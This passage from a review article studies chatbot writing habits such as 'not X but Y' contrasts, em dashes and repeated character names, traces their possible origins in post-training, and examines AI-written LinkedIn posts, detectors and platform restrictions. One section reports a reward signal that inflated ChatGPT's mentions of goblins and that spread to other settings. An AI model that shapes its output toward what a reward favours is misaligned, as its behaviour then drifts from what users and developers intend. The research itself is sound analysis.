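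Zamaraeva and colleagues also cite a broader study by Druck and others, which compared 10,000 web articles written before ChatGPT with 90,000 written by nine recent models. GPT-6 Astra used corrective phrasing of all kinds about 12 times as often as the human writers. *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious* (Oremus, 2026) reports a lower figure from Pangram, which sells AI-detection software and estimates that "not just X but Y" is three times as common in AI writing as in human writing. Oremus also reports that the financial newspaper Barron's found that use of the construction in company documents more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. *Your shareholder letter sounds like ChatGPT wrote it* (Liebergall, 2026) puts Barron's count for 2025 at 208 documents.

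The habit also appears in Mandarin. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) found that five commercial models used the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y" at 2.5 to 9.2 times the human rate. These ratios are rough because the human texts contained only 38 examples and were written for different prompts.

Peng and colleagues also asked whether each contrast was needed. "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" helps someone who has just upgraded the CPU without success. If nobody has mentioned the CPU, the sentence corrects a mistake that no one made. The researchers used a language model to label 307 contrasts by the five models, then audited its labels. It labeled 53% of them unnecessary, compared with 33% of 33 human examples. Only 1.3% of the models' contrasts were wrong, so fact-checking would miss most of what irritates readers.

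*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026), named after the classical term for self-correction, compared three sizes of Claude with human writers and found that the difference between them also varied by genre. In speeches, the models used 33.5 emphatic corrections per 10,000 words and people used 14.9. In informal answers to questions, the models used 1.3 and people used 8.2. Neither difference would remain significant after correction for the number of genres tested.

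The second result may also come from counting errors. In an Italian test, 82% of the detector's hits in model text were real corrections, but only 17% of its hits in human text were. If the English detector made similar errors, the models' lead in speeches would grow, while most of the gap in informal answers would disappear.

### Em dashes, formatting and endings

Most keyboards have no em dash key, so people usually need a shortcut or autocorrect to type one, while a model can produce one as easily as a comma. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports that em dashes became more common in medical preprints, and *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports the same for congressional press releases between 2021 and 2025.

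In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) measured twelve models directly. Each wrote essays of about 1,000 words on everyday topics, first without restrictions and then with an instruction to avoid Markdown, the plain-text code for headings, lists and bold type. The table gives rates per 1,000 words for seven of the models.

| Writer | Em dashes, no restrictions | Em dashes, Markdown forbidden | Markdown features, no restrictions |
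|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 | 6.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 | 1.47 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 | 5.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.91 |
| Eight published human essays | 3.23 | – | – |

Em dash use in the human essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so an essay with many em dashes may come from a person who uses them often. Several models fell below the human average, and Llama used none.

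Dead Language Society's *Why ChatGPT writes like that* attributes the models' frequent groups of three to people's own liking for them, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". A study would therefore have to count threes in comparable human writing to show that models overuse them. The nearest evidence on uplifting endings is Mak and Walasek's study of 4,820 student reports, as summarised by Zamaraeva and colleagues. The reports' overall tone became more positive after ChatGPT's release, but this doesn't show that their endings changed.

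### A definition of overuse

Character names make overuse easy to measure because each name is a distinct choice that a program can count. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models. Following Paech and others, they define "slop" as phrasing that appears orders of magnitude more often in model output than in human text, a narrower sense than low-effort content. By that definition, a construction that models use three times as often as people do isn't slop.

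Their own measure does not need a list of suspect names:

**Slop Ratio = sum over all names of (uses × (uses − 1)) ÷ (characters × (characters − 1))**

Across 19 of the models, the chance that two characters picked at random share a name averaged 7.3%. If four of ten characters are called Elara and the other six each have a different name, that chance is 12 ÷ 90, or 13%. More than a fifth of a model's characters typically shared the most common name. In French stories, 16.6% of characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of babies in the French register.

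The same idea could apply to the endings of posts or the first words of a hook if a program could sort them into types. The ratio measures repetition but not where it came from.

### What the methods can show about cause

The excess-vocabulary method compares a word's frequency with the frequency expected from earlier years. Suppose a word appeared in 1% of abstracts every year until 2022 and in 4% in 2024. If nothing else changed, chatbots affected at least 3% of the 2024 abstracts, and probably more, because a chatbot doesn't use the word every time. According to Boggia, Kobak and colleagues applied the method to more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of those from 2024, and about 40% in some groups of abstracts.

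This method shows when a habit spread, but not why models have it. It can also count changes in people's own language as machine writing. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes research by Hiromu Yakura and others, who found that "delve" and other words typical of ChatGPT became more common in conversational podcasts and academic talks. Some people may now use these words without a chatbot's help.

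Grammatical profiling counts features such as passive verbs and types of clause, so it can detect a style even after a developer has removed the words best known as signs of it. Reinhart and colleagues found that models differed from human writers in grammar and rhetoric. The difference was greater for models tuned to follow instructions than for base models, and it persisted in larger models. This suggests that post-training contributes to the difference, but the result doesn't show which part of post-training is responsible, since it includes example answers, raters' preferences and more.

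Comparing a base model with its tuned version, as Juzek and Ward did for Llama's vocabulary, has the same limitation. Such comparisons can also give opposite results for different features. Freeburg found four em dashes in about 8,000 words from a Llama base model and none in about 9,000 from the tuned version. Four is a tiny number, but Llama's post-training clearly did not create a habit of using em dashes. Researchers can narrow the cause further by testing a model after each stage of post-training, but only if the developer publishes the intermediate versions.

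### The case for raters

Raters favour some of these contrasts. Zamaraeva and colleagues examined two collections of human preferences from NVIDIA, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. At equal length, an answer containing "rather than" had 37% higher odds of winning in the first and 24% higher odds in the second. If two answers were otherwise equal, the one with the phrase would win about 58% of the time in the first and 55% in the second. Under the idealised formula for RLHF, with a beta of 0.1, the smaller preference would multiply a model's odds of using the phrase by almost nine.

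A preference of this size could therefore produce a strong habit. But the comparison adjusts only for length, and answers with "rather than" may also explain things better. To isolate the phrase's effect, the researchers scored 424 sentences from research papers with four open reward models, once as written and once without the "rather than" clause. All four gave the full sentences higher scores on average. More than half of the gain remained when another clause of the same length replaced the contrast, so the models were partly rewarding extra text. They still scored the original above the replacement in 67% to 71% of cases.

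Peng and colleagues found a similar preference in Mandarin. Three of five reward models usually scored "not X, but Y" above "Y, not X", even where the correction was unnecessary, but one scored "Y, not X" higher.

Evidence from successive stages of training is less favourable to this explanation. In English, Tülu 3 used "rather than" 0.04 times per 1,000 words after training on example answers, 0.09 times after DPO and 0.04 times in its final version. In Mandarin, Peng and colleagues found that contrasts increased at both stages in Tülu and in another open family, OLMo 2. Contrasts also increased at the first stage in three other families, the only stage they had for those models. Yet ten of the twelve open versions they tested used contrasts less than people did, so an increase during training does not by itself show overuse. Peng and colleagues describe their evidence as observational.

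Tülu is also a weak test of what human raters do, because GPT-4o judged its preference data. In that data, answers with "rather than" had only 9% higher odds of winning, and those with "not X but Y" had 19% lower odds. A commercial model trained on preferences like those in HelpSteer could behave differently.

Boggia thinks preference tuning is probably the decisive cause, but calls this attribution "inferential". The attribution extends Juzek and Ward's work on single words to a whole construction, and Boggia's own measurements include no base model.

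Raters judge one answer at a time, so their choices could also explain why the habit survived after readers tired of it. Two members of Zamaraeva's team labelled 652 uses of "rather than" from 2026 papers. One found 11.5% of them annoying and the other 8.3%, and they seldom objected to the same ones. But the average paper contained eight uses, so the researchers estimate that about half of the papers would annoy each reader at least once. They labelled the uses without knowing the source, but both had expected the newer papers to annoy them.

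### Rival explanations

Boggia also blames the text that base models learn from, which includes advertising copy and motivational posts. This would give feeds another way to influence models, even if no vote or click entered training. A platform makes a formula popular, people write thousands of posts that follow it, and a base model learns from the posts. Such training text would also explain why the models used emphatic corrections heavily when Boggia asked for speeches or promotional text. But Boggia acknowledges that nobody has measured how much this writing contributes. It also doesn't explain why tuned models differ from human writers more than base models do or, unless the training text changed between the two models, why GPT-6-sol uses "rather than" about 25 times as often as GPT-4o.

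The example answers that developers use in post-training are a more direct source. According to Mozo Quesada and colleagues, Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring pairing of a character named Elias with a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Few other habits have such a clearly documented origin. The increase in Mandarin contrasts after training on examples also supports this explanation. However, it does not explain why the examples contained the habit, and Tülu shows that such training need not lead to overuse.

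Freeburg attributes em dashes to Markdown, which is common in the documentation and forum posts that models learn from. Dashes there often separate items or sections. When a user forbids headings and lists, Freeburg argues, the model can still mark a break with an em dash, because em dashes also belong in ordinary prose. GPT-4.1 fits this account well, since it dropped its Markdown under that instruction but kept most of its em dashes. Claude Opus 4.6 used little Markdown to begin with and lost nearly all its em dashes under the same instruction, which the account explains poorly.

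The account is also hard to disprove, because Freeburg attributes a high rate to tuning that amplified the tendency and a low rate to tuning that suppressed it. Freeburg also discusses Goedecke's suggestion that models learned em dashes from digitised nineteenth-century books, but this does not easily explain Llama's rate of zero either.

Models also learn from other models. Developers use generated text as example answers, and the web now contains a great deal of it. Elyas Masrour of Pangram told Oremus that this makes an established habit very hard to remove. Models that judge answers can also reinforce the habit. In Peng's study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 preferred answers with a contrast to versions that simply stated the point, and its preference was at least as strong when the contrast was unnecessary. Copying explains how a habit spreads and persists, but the first model must have acquired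 it some other way. GPT-4o's low rate of "rather than" suggests that later models did not get that phrase mainly by imitating GPT-4o.

The house style may also come from decoding, the process by which a model picks each next word. Oremus explains that after "This is", "not just" is a safe continuation that postpones the harder choice of how to describe the subject. The model can then name the obvious description, reject it and finish with a livelier one. But Llama, GPT-4o and GPT-6-sol all write from left to right, and their habits differ greatly. Boggia therefore treats decoding as a secondary influence, and notes that Juzek and Ward found no evidence that it caused the overuse of individual words.

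Some people suspect that chatbots picked up the formal English of raters in countries such as Kenya. This is plausible for words like "delve", but Juzek and Ward's recruits from such countries showed at most a slight preference for chatbot vocabulary, and the experiment had no comparison group from elsewhere. Regional English also can't easily explain the Mandarin contrasts, or the frequent corrections that Boggia found in Claude's Italian.

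Zamaraeva and colleagues add an explanation that fits research papers well. Developers train models to be honest about uncertainty, and a phrase such as "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism" is an easy way to show caution. The researchers tested this with UltraFeedback, a collection of answers that models wrote under randomly chosen instructions. Compared with an instruction to be helpful, an instruction to be honest raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% and of "not X but Y" by 34%, but lowered the odds of "not only X but Y" by 32%.

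Because the instructions were assigned at random, this is good evidence that they caused the difference. But the evidence comes from giving instructions to models from 2023, and training for honesty might have a different effect. The explanation also does little to account for a line like "Punctuality isn't about the clock", which expresses no uncertainty.

Zamaraeva and colleagues also mention an explanation from Cybernetic Forests' essay *It's Not Just X. It's Y*. As they summarise it, the proposed cause is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. Tülu's use of "rather than" did not increase during this stage, the last in its training.

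### One style or many

The similarities between models are real. In the stories that Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected, Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which put 96 prompts to 105 models eight times each, studies the same convergence in one-word answers, such as "oak" and "serendipity". Its evidence on training stages is correlational. As a better test, it proposes training an open model with and without the synthetic examples that contain the popular word.

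But each model has its own habits. In English stories, Gemma 3 often named characters Tiber, a name that was rare elsewhere. Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style* describes a test of short texts about diabetes written by ChatGPT and Gemini. The test used a method from literary scholarship to compare how often the texts used common words, with a smaller distance suggesting the same author. A sample of ChatGPT's texts had a distance of 0.92 from the rest of ChatGPT's texts and 1.49 from Gemini's. ChatGPT preferred the word "glucose", while Gemini preferred "sugar".

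The same construction can differ in tone from one writer to another. Zamaraeva and colleagues had GPT-6-sol rate how much more favourably each "rather than" sentence presented the chosen option than the rejected one. The average gap was 1.22 points in the human-written 2019 papers, 1.86 in those by GPT-6-sol and 0.81 in those by Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. GPT-6-sol's contrasts therefore tend to belittle the rejected option, while Claude's are milder than the human authors'.

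This mixture of shared and separate habits fits a common set of pressures that each developer handles differently.

### Attempts to remove the habits

Users can reduce or remove some habits by asking. In Boggia's Italian tests, a one-sentence instruction to write affirmatively cut Claude's emphatic corrections by 72% in speeches and 70% in arguments. Prohibiting em dashes by name eliminated them in Claude Opus 4.6, but GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 per 1,000 words in Freeburg's test.

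Further training can do more. Boggia tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 797 plainly written answers, and its emphatic corrections fell from 75.4 to 1.7 per 10,000 words. That is well below the human rate, so the model had probably also lost some useful corrections. In an earlier attempt using DPO with 570 preference pairs, the model learned to tell plain answers from emphatic ones but not to write plainly, and the rate rose from 60.3 to 68.9.

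Banning particular expressions can move the repetition to others. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned each model's 20 favourite names, the chance that two characters shared one of these favourites fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, but the chance that they shared some other name rose from about 0.3% to 1.4%. Gemma, for example, began to favour the name Hemlock. Overall, repetition still fell by more than three-quarters, but the names became stranger. In English stories, the share of characters with a name from the American register fell from 52% to 20%.

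In a better method, the model wrote each story with blanks for the names, then suggested five sets of names to fill them. A program that tracked earlier choices picked a set without overused names. This reduced the overall chance of a shared name to 0.4% and kept far more real names than the ban did, but it used more than three times as much text per story.

Developers have made similar changes on a larger scale. The em dash rate in OpenAI's models fell from 10.62 per 1,000 words in GPT-4.1 to 1.43 in GPT-5.4. Freeburg cites a post in which Sam Altman acknowledged that the company had adjusted em dash frequency in response to user preference. The post makes a deliberate reduction plausible but does not show how OpenAI achieved it.

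OpenAI has been more open about a stranger habit, ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but two-thirds of the mentions. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that OpenAI compared training outputs that contained such words with those that didn't, and found that one reward signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures. OpenAI attributes the habit's spread beyond the Nerdy personality to later training.

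OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says the company retired the personality in March, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its mentions of goblins increased again. The episode is the best evidence that a reward can create a verbal habit in a leading chatbot and that the habit can spread to other settings. But the reward was meant for one playful personality, so the episode doesn't show that ordinary raters' choices produced the more familiar parts of the house style.

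"Not X but Y" has proved harder to remove. Laurentia Romaniuk, a product manager at OpenAI, acknowledged to Oremus in July 2026 that ChatGPT overused what she called "contrastive phrasing", and said the company was working to broaden the chatbot's repertoire. The October measurements show that GPT-6-sol and GPT-6 Astra still used it heavily. When Zamaraeva and colleagues had GPT-6-sol revise its own papers, "rather than" became slightly less common, but "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77 per 1,000 words. The researchers also used Claude to draft parts of their article, and removed ten uses of "rather than" by hand.

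## How LLM-written posts fare with readers and platforms

People now post chatbot-written text in the same feeds where hooks and one-sentence paragraphs were already popular, so researchers can check whether text that pleases raters also does well there. Most of the evidence comes from LinkedIn. Its posts are often long enough for detection software to judge, and the company has spent much of 2026 trying to keep generic AI-written posts out of feeds.

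### How much of LinkedIn is AI-written

The most widely reported figures come from Pangram, an AI-detection company that released a Chrome extension in April 2026 to check posts as people scroll. Some users agreed to share their results, and Pangram published an analysis on 9 July. According to PPC Land, the analysis covered 1,002,627 posts on five platforms, counted each post once and left out anything shorter than 50 words. The table gives the share that Pangram judged to be fully AI-generated, as reported in The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*.

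| Platform | Posts of 50–250 words | Posts over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

LinkedIn supplied about a third of the posts but 62% of those Pangram flagged. Reddit's figures are low mainly because 72% of its items were replies, and people wrote 98% of those.

Pangram benefits commercially when the problem looks large, and its sample consists of people who chose to install a detector. Max Spero, the company's chief executive, argues in 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* that this makes the figures a lower bound, because such people are more likely to block or mute AI posters. That is plausible, but the bias could also go the other way, since someone may install a detector because their feed is already full of AI-written posts. Pangram also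 counted each post once, however many people saw it, so the figures don't show how much of what people read is AI-written.

Pangram says its detector wrongly flags only about one human-written text in 10,000. At that rate, errors would hardly affect the table, but a detector's error rate depends on the kind of text it checks. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, ran EditLens, an open detector that Pangram helped to develop, on 109,355 LinkedIn posts from before ChatGPT's release. EditLens put 6.56% of them in its highest class, "AI-generated". The July figures came from a different detector, so this doesn't refute Pangram's claim, but some people on LinkedIn were evidently already writing in a way that a detector can mistake for a chatbot's.

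Another detection firm, Originality.ai, has published higher figures. PPC Land reports that the firm judged 53.7% of 3,368 long posts from 99 influential profiles "likely AI" in January 2026. *Tired of AI Slop on Your LinkedIn Feed?* (Shibu, 2026) reports that in July the firm found more than moderate AI use in 81% of 5,000 LinkedIn posts. The 81% would include posts that people drafted and a chatbot rewrote, which Pangram's 41% leaves out, so the two figures need not conflict. LinkedIn told The Wall Street Journal that it disputed the firms' findings but gave no comparable figures.

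### Engagement with AI-written posts

The largest academic study of how such posts perform is also by Wu and colleagues. They used EditLens to give 995,629 public LinkedIn posts an AI score from 0 (human-written) to 1 (AI-generated). The posts came from 420,288 authors and were published between June 2025 and February 2026. The table shows how engagement changed with a 0.1 rise in that score. The percentages are converted from the study's coefficients.

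| Posts compared | Held constant | Reactions and comments | Reactions | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | Nothing | −1.2% | −2.9% | +10.2% |
| All posts | Followers and date | +0.9% | −0.6% | +10.0% |
| All posts | Also length, links, hashtags, tone and topic | −2.6% | −3.4% | +3.4% |
| Posts by the same author | Followers and date | +1.5% | +1.5% | +1.9% |
| Posts by the same author | Also length, links, hashtags, tone and topic | about 0 | about 0 | +0.4% |

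The last two rows are better evidence about the text because they compare each author only with themselves, while the first three compare different people. Authors who use a lot of AI tend to get fewer reactions and more comments than other authors, and the study could only partly adjust for audience size because it had no follower count for 63% of posts. This difference in comparisons is why the first row could be read as evidence that AI writing puts readers off and the fourth as evidence that it attracts them.

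The gain in the fourth row is small. A typical post in the study drew 76 reactions and comments, so a 1.5% gain is about one more. Most of the gain comes from features that have little to do with a chatbot's word choice. Ten measured features accounted for 92% of it, with greater length contributing 60% and fewer links 34%. Writers could get nearly all of the benefit by making their posts longer and leaving out links.

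Using a chatbot may still lead authors to write longer posts, since it makes them easier to write. Or people may write more, and ask a chatbot for help, when they have something important to announce. Either way, the study gives little sign that LinkedIn users reward or punish AI style apart from length. It did not count hooks, lists of three or the "not X but Y" construction, so their effects could still cancel each other out.

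Only some of the features that raters favour do well on LinkedIn. The next table combines the earlier evidence on raters with Wu and colleagues' comparisons of posts by the same author.

| Feature | Raters comparing answers | Engagement on LinkedIn | In posts with higher AI scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the length | Usually prefer longer answers | 24% more | Longer |
| Bulleted lines | Usually prefer them | Slightly less | More common |
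| Emojis | Depends on the rater | Almost no difference | More common |
| Positive tone | Liked by some groups of raters | More | Slightly less positive |
| Request for comments | No evidence | More, especially comments | More common |
| Question at the end | Little reason to reward it | Slightly less | Less common |

The last row is relevant to the flat-tyre post. When authors ended a post with a question, it got about 6% fewer reactions and 1% fewer comments than their other posts. Posts with an explicit request got about 60% more comments, but some of these authors offered something in return. One promised a guide to making money on LinkedIn to anyone who commented "TRUST". The comparison is evidence against the standard advice to end with a question, though not proof, because authors may save closing questions for weaker posts.

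Greater AI use is also associated with more frequent posting. Wu and colleagues split each author's posts into an earlier and a later half. Among 6,616 authors whose average AI score rose by at least 0.1, engagement per post was 5.6% higher in the later half, and posting frequency was 10.7% higher. The extra posts would therefore have added more to these authors' total engagement than the increase in engagement per post. But authors whose scores fell also posted 4.5% more often, so AI use explains only part of the increase in posting.

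None of this evidence comes from experiments. An author who decides to build a following may at the same time start using a chatbot, post more often and take more care over each post. Some of the comments may also be automated, since LinkedIn says it blocks hundreds of thousands of attempts to post automated comments every day.

### Unlabelled, suspected and labelled AI text

Experiments can separate the effect of a post's text from the effect of its author. For *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues took six real posts from before 2020 and had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small open model Gemma 3, rewrite each one under four instructions. They showed 214 LinkedIn users one original and three rewritten posts without saying that AI was involved.

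On a five-point scale, the rewritten posts scored 0.016 points higher for trustworthiness and 0.013 higher for transparency. Both differences are close to zero, and the study was large enough to make an average effect of more than about 0.15 points unlikely. Participants trusted posts more when the model was told to fit them to LinkedIn than when it was told simply to refine them. They also trusted posts more when the model had added a new idea, although the author had never checked it.

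When later asked who had written each post, participants recognised 67% of the originals as human but only 43% of the rewritten posts as AI. Telling the models not to sound like AI didn't help. Participants spotted 45% of those posts, compared with 39% of the ones the models had only refined.

Participants who said they had judged posts by whether they sounded like AI rated the rewritten ones lower. The correlation is weak (−0.18 for trustworthiness), and the study did not experimentally vary participants' suspicion. But the result fits the idea that a stylistic device loses its appeal once a reader associates it with a chatbot, as may have happened with "nuanced" among Juzek and Ward's participants.

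Studies of disclosure give better evidence that suspicion itself lowers ratings. In an experiment by Jakesch and others, described by Joos and colleagues, every Airbnb profile was human-written, but readers had less trust in hosts who were labelled as having used AI. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) adds that this happened only when readers believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Most LinkedIn users know that their feeds also mix human and AI writing.

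*LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews similar results for other kinds of text. Parshakov and others found that people preferred AI-written answers until they learned their source, and Zhang and Gosline found that disclosure reduced the advantage of AI-written adverts. In 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that people and organisations lost trust by disclosing their use of AI. Rae found that disclosure didn't change readers' trust in the text but made its creator seem less qualified and hard-working.

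AI labels on social media posts have less consistent effects. Wu and colleagues cite a TikTok study in which labels reduced engagement, while Joos and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and Yang in which labels had no significant effect on credibility. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had limited effects otherwise. Differences in label wording and type of content probably explain some of the disagreement.

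These label experiments all change what readers believe about a text's author, so they don't show that readers tire of a construction. Ratings may drop because readers believe the author made no effort, which *Know Your Author* (2026), a study of short fiction, proposes as a reason for marking down AI-written work. To test for tiredness, researchers could show one group a feed full of "not X but Y" and another group the same posts in plain wording, then have both rate a new post that contains the construction. If the first group liked the new post less, even when told that a person had written it, repetition would be the cause. There is good evidence so far that readers often mark down text they believe is AI-written, but it is only plausible that overused devices lead them to believe it.

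### LinkedIn's measures in 2026

LinkedIn encouraged AI writing before it began restricting it, offering a "Write with AI" button, later renamed "Enhance post", in its posting box. In May 2026 Laura Lorenzetti, a LinkedIn vice-president and executive editor, announced measures against generic AI-written posts, automated comments and videos designed only to hold attention. Engadget's *LinkedIn doesn't want your AI slop anymore* reports that the targets included obvious signs of AI such as "it's not X, it's Y". Lorenzetti said AI-assisted posts were still welcome if they contained original ideas. Pangram, whose report Pash (2026) quotes in *LinkedIn found in the deep end of the AI slop pool*, judged the announcement itself to be AI-generated.

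LinkedIn stops recommending posts it considers generic but does not delete them, so they seldom spread beyond the author's connections and followers. In Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop*, Lorenzetti says that editors use detailed definitions to label thousands of posts as generic or original, usually with several people judging each post. The company trains its detection models on these labels.

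On 30 July LinkedIn added a "Seems like AI slop" option to the menu on each post. Hari Srinivasan, LinkedIn's chief product officer, explained, "Slop is hard to define and the definition changes" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). He also said the company was replacing its "enhance" tool with one that proofreads a post without changing the writer's voice.

About two weeks later, Srinivasan reported that more than a million people had clicked the button, according to Rogelberg's *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (2026). Some outlets instead reported a million clicks, which could come from fewer people. Srinivasan also said that views of content LinkedIn classifies as AI slop had fallen by 40%. TechRadar's *Over a million people have clicked LinkedIn's "seems like AI slop" button* adds that authors whose posts attract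 enough reports may now see a message about the reports in their statistics.

The 40% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because LinkedIn decides which posts count as slop, restricts them, and then counts their views. If the restrictions work at all, views of those posts must fall. The figure doesn't cover AI-written posts that LinkedIn misses, and TechSpot notes that LinkedIn hasn't said whether the total volume of AI content is falling.

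By October, LinkedIn's editor-in-chief, Dan Roth, was warning authors that AI-written posts do badly. In CNN's *Even LinkedIn is getting tired of your AI-written posts* (2026), he describes people who run a draft through a chatbot, post the result and then ask his team why it performed poorly. Roth's account seems to contradict Wu and colleagues, but their data end in February, three months before LinkedIn announced the restrictions. His examples also come from people who sought help because a post had done badly. If AI-written posts have done worse since May, it could be because LinkedIn decided to show them to fewer people, rather than because readers' tastes changed.

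### Editors and users as raters

LinkedIn's editors do much the same job as the raters who compare chatbots' answers, but LinkedIn wants a model that marks down predictable text, which model judges have tended to favour. An editor who reads hundreds of posts is likely to notice a rhetorical device that recurs across them, which a rater comparing two answers has no way to record. LinkedIn has described what its editors look for, whereas the code X published in 2025 includes a "slop score" but doesn't define it.

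LinkedIn says that in early tests its system identified generic content correctly 94% of the time. The Decoder's *LinkedIn's war on AI slop is not just a policy update* points out that the company has published nothing about how often the system restricts legitimate posts. The share of restricted posts that are original depends on how common generic posts are. If the system is right about 94% of generic posts and 94% of original ones, and 30% of all posts are generic, about one in eight of the posts it restricts will be original. If 10% are generic, more than a third of the restricted posts will be original.

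Some of these errors could be hard to correct. Lorenzetti says the system also learns from how members engage with posts. If it restricts an original post by mistake, few people will see the post or react to it, and the lack of reactions may seem to confirm that the post was dull.

Users who press the button are another new group of raters, and SiliconANGLE's *LinkedIn cracks down on users posting ‘AI slop’ after previously encouraging it* (2026) reports that their flags also help to train the detection models. These users have no guidelines, and the same button covers both whether a chatbot wrote the post and whether the post is any good. Even if a million people flagged posts, they would be fewer than one in a thousand of LinkedIn's members, and they would probably dislike AI writing more than most members do.

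Readers will often guess wrong about whether AI wrote a post. In the experiment by Joos and colleagues, readers took 43% of the AI-rewritten posts for AI, but also 22% of the originals. In a feed with equal numbers of each, about a third of the posts they took for AI would have been written without it. Users' reports on LinkedIn may be more accurate, since fully generated posts could be easier to spot and users can ignore posts they are unsure about. Srinivasan says that no single report determines how far a post spreads and that LinkedIn has safeguards against unfair targeting.

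A false accusation of using AI can harm a creator. Shibu recounts the case of Nikolai Savic, who makes cooking videos for five million followers on TikTok. TikTok labelled some of them as AI-generated although Savic had edited them by hand, and he says the labels badly damaged his reputation.

### The case for AI help

Roth doesn't object to all AI writing on LinkedIn, and told CNN that "not everyone is a born communicator". Someone with useful experience but little confidence in writing might not post at all without a chatbot's help. The results from Joos and colleagues support this use. Their models mostly reworked posts that people had already written, and readers trusted the reworked versions as much as the originals.

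The argument is strongest for people who write in a second language. Readers may judge them by their grammar even when their ideas are sound, and a chatbot can easily remove that disadvantage. LinkedIn's new proofreading tool will help with mistakes, but a writer who can't find a natural way to phrase a thought may need the kind of rewriting the company has withdrawn.

There is little direct evidence on how much second-language writers gain. Wu and colleagues found higher average AI scores in Brazil (0.589), Pakistan (0.519) and India (0.513) than in the United States (0.492) and Britain (0.480), but this is weak evidence that people rely on chatbots more when English isn't their first language. Only 6% of the Brazilian posts were in English, and authors' average score on those was 0.483, slightly below the American average. Brazil's high average therefore comes from posts in other languages,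 mostly the writers' own, and may reflect how the detector scores those languages. Among English posts, scores were higher in Germany and the Netherlands than in the United States, but lower in France.

A person's country is also a poor guide to their first language, especially in India, Pakistan or Nigeria, where many professionals have used English since childhood. If a detector tends to misclassify careful, formal English as AI-written, high scores in these countries could partly be false positives. A platform that restricts posts for sounding like AI would then disadvantage some second-language writers who wrote every word themselves.
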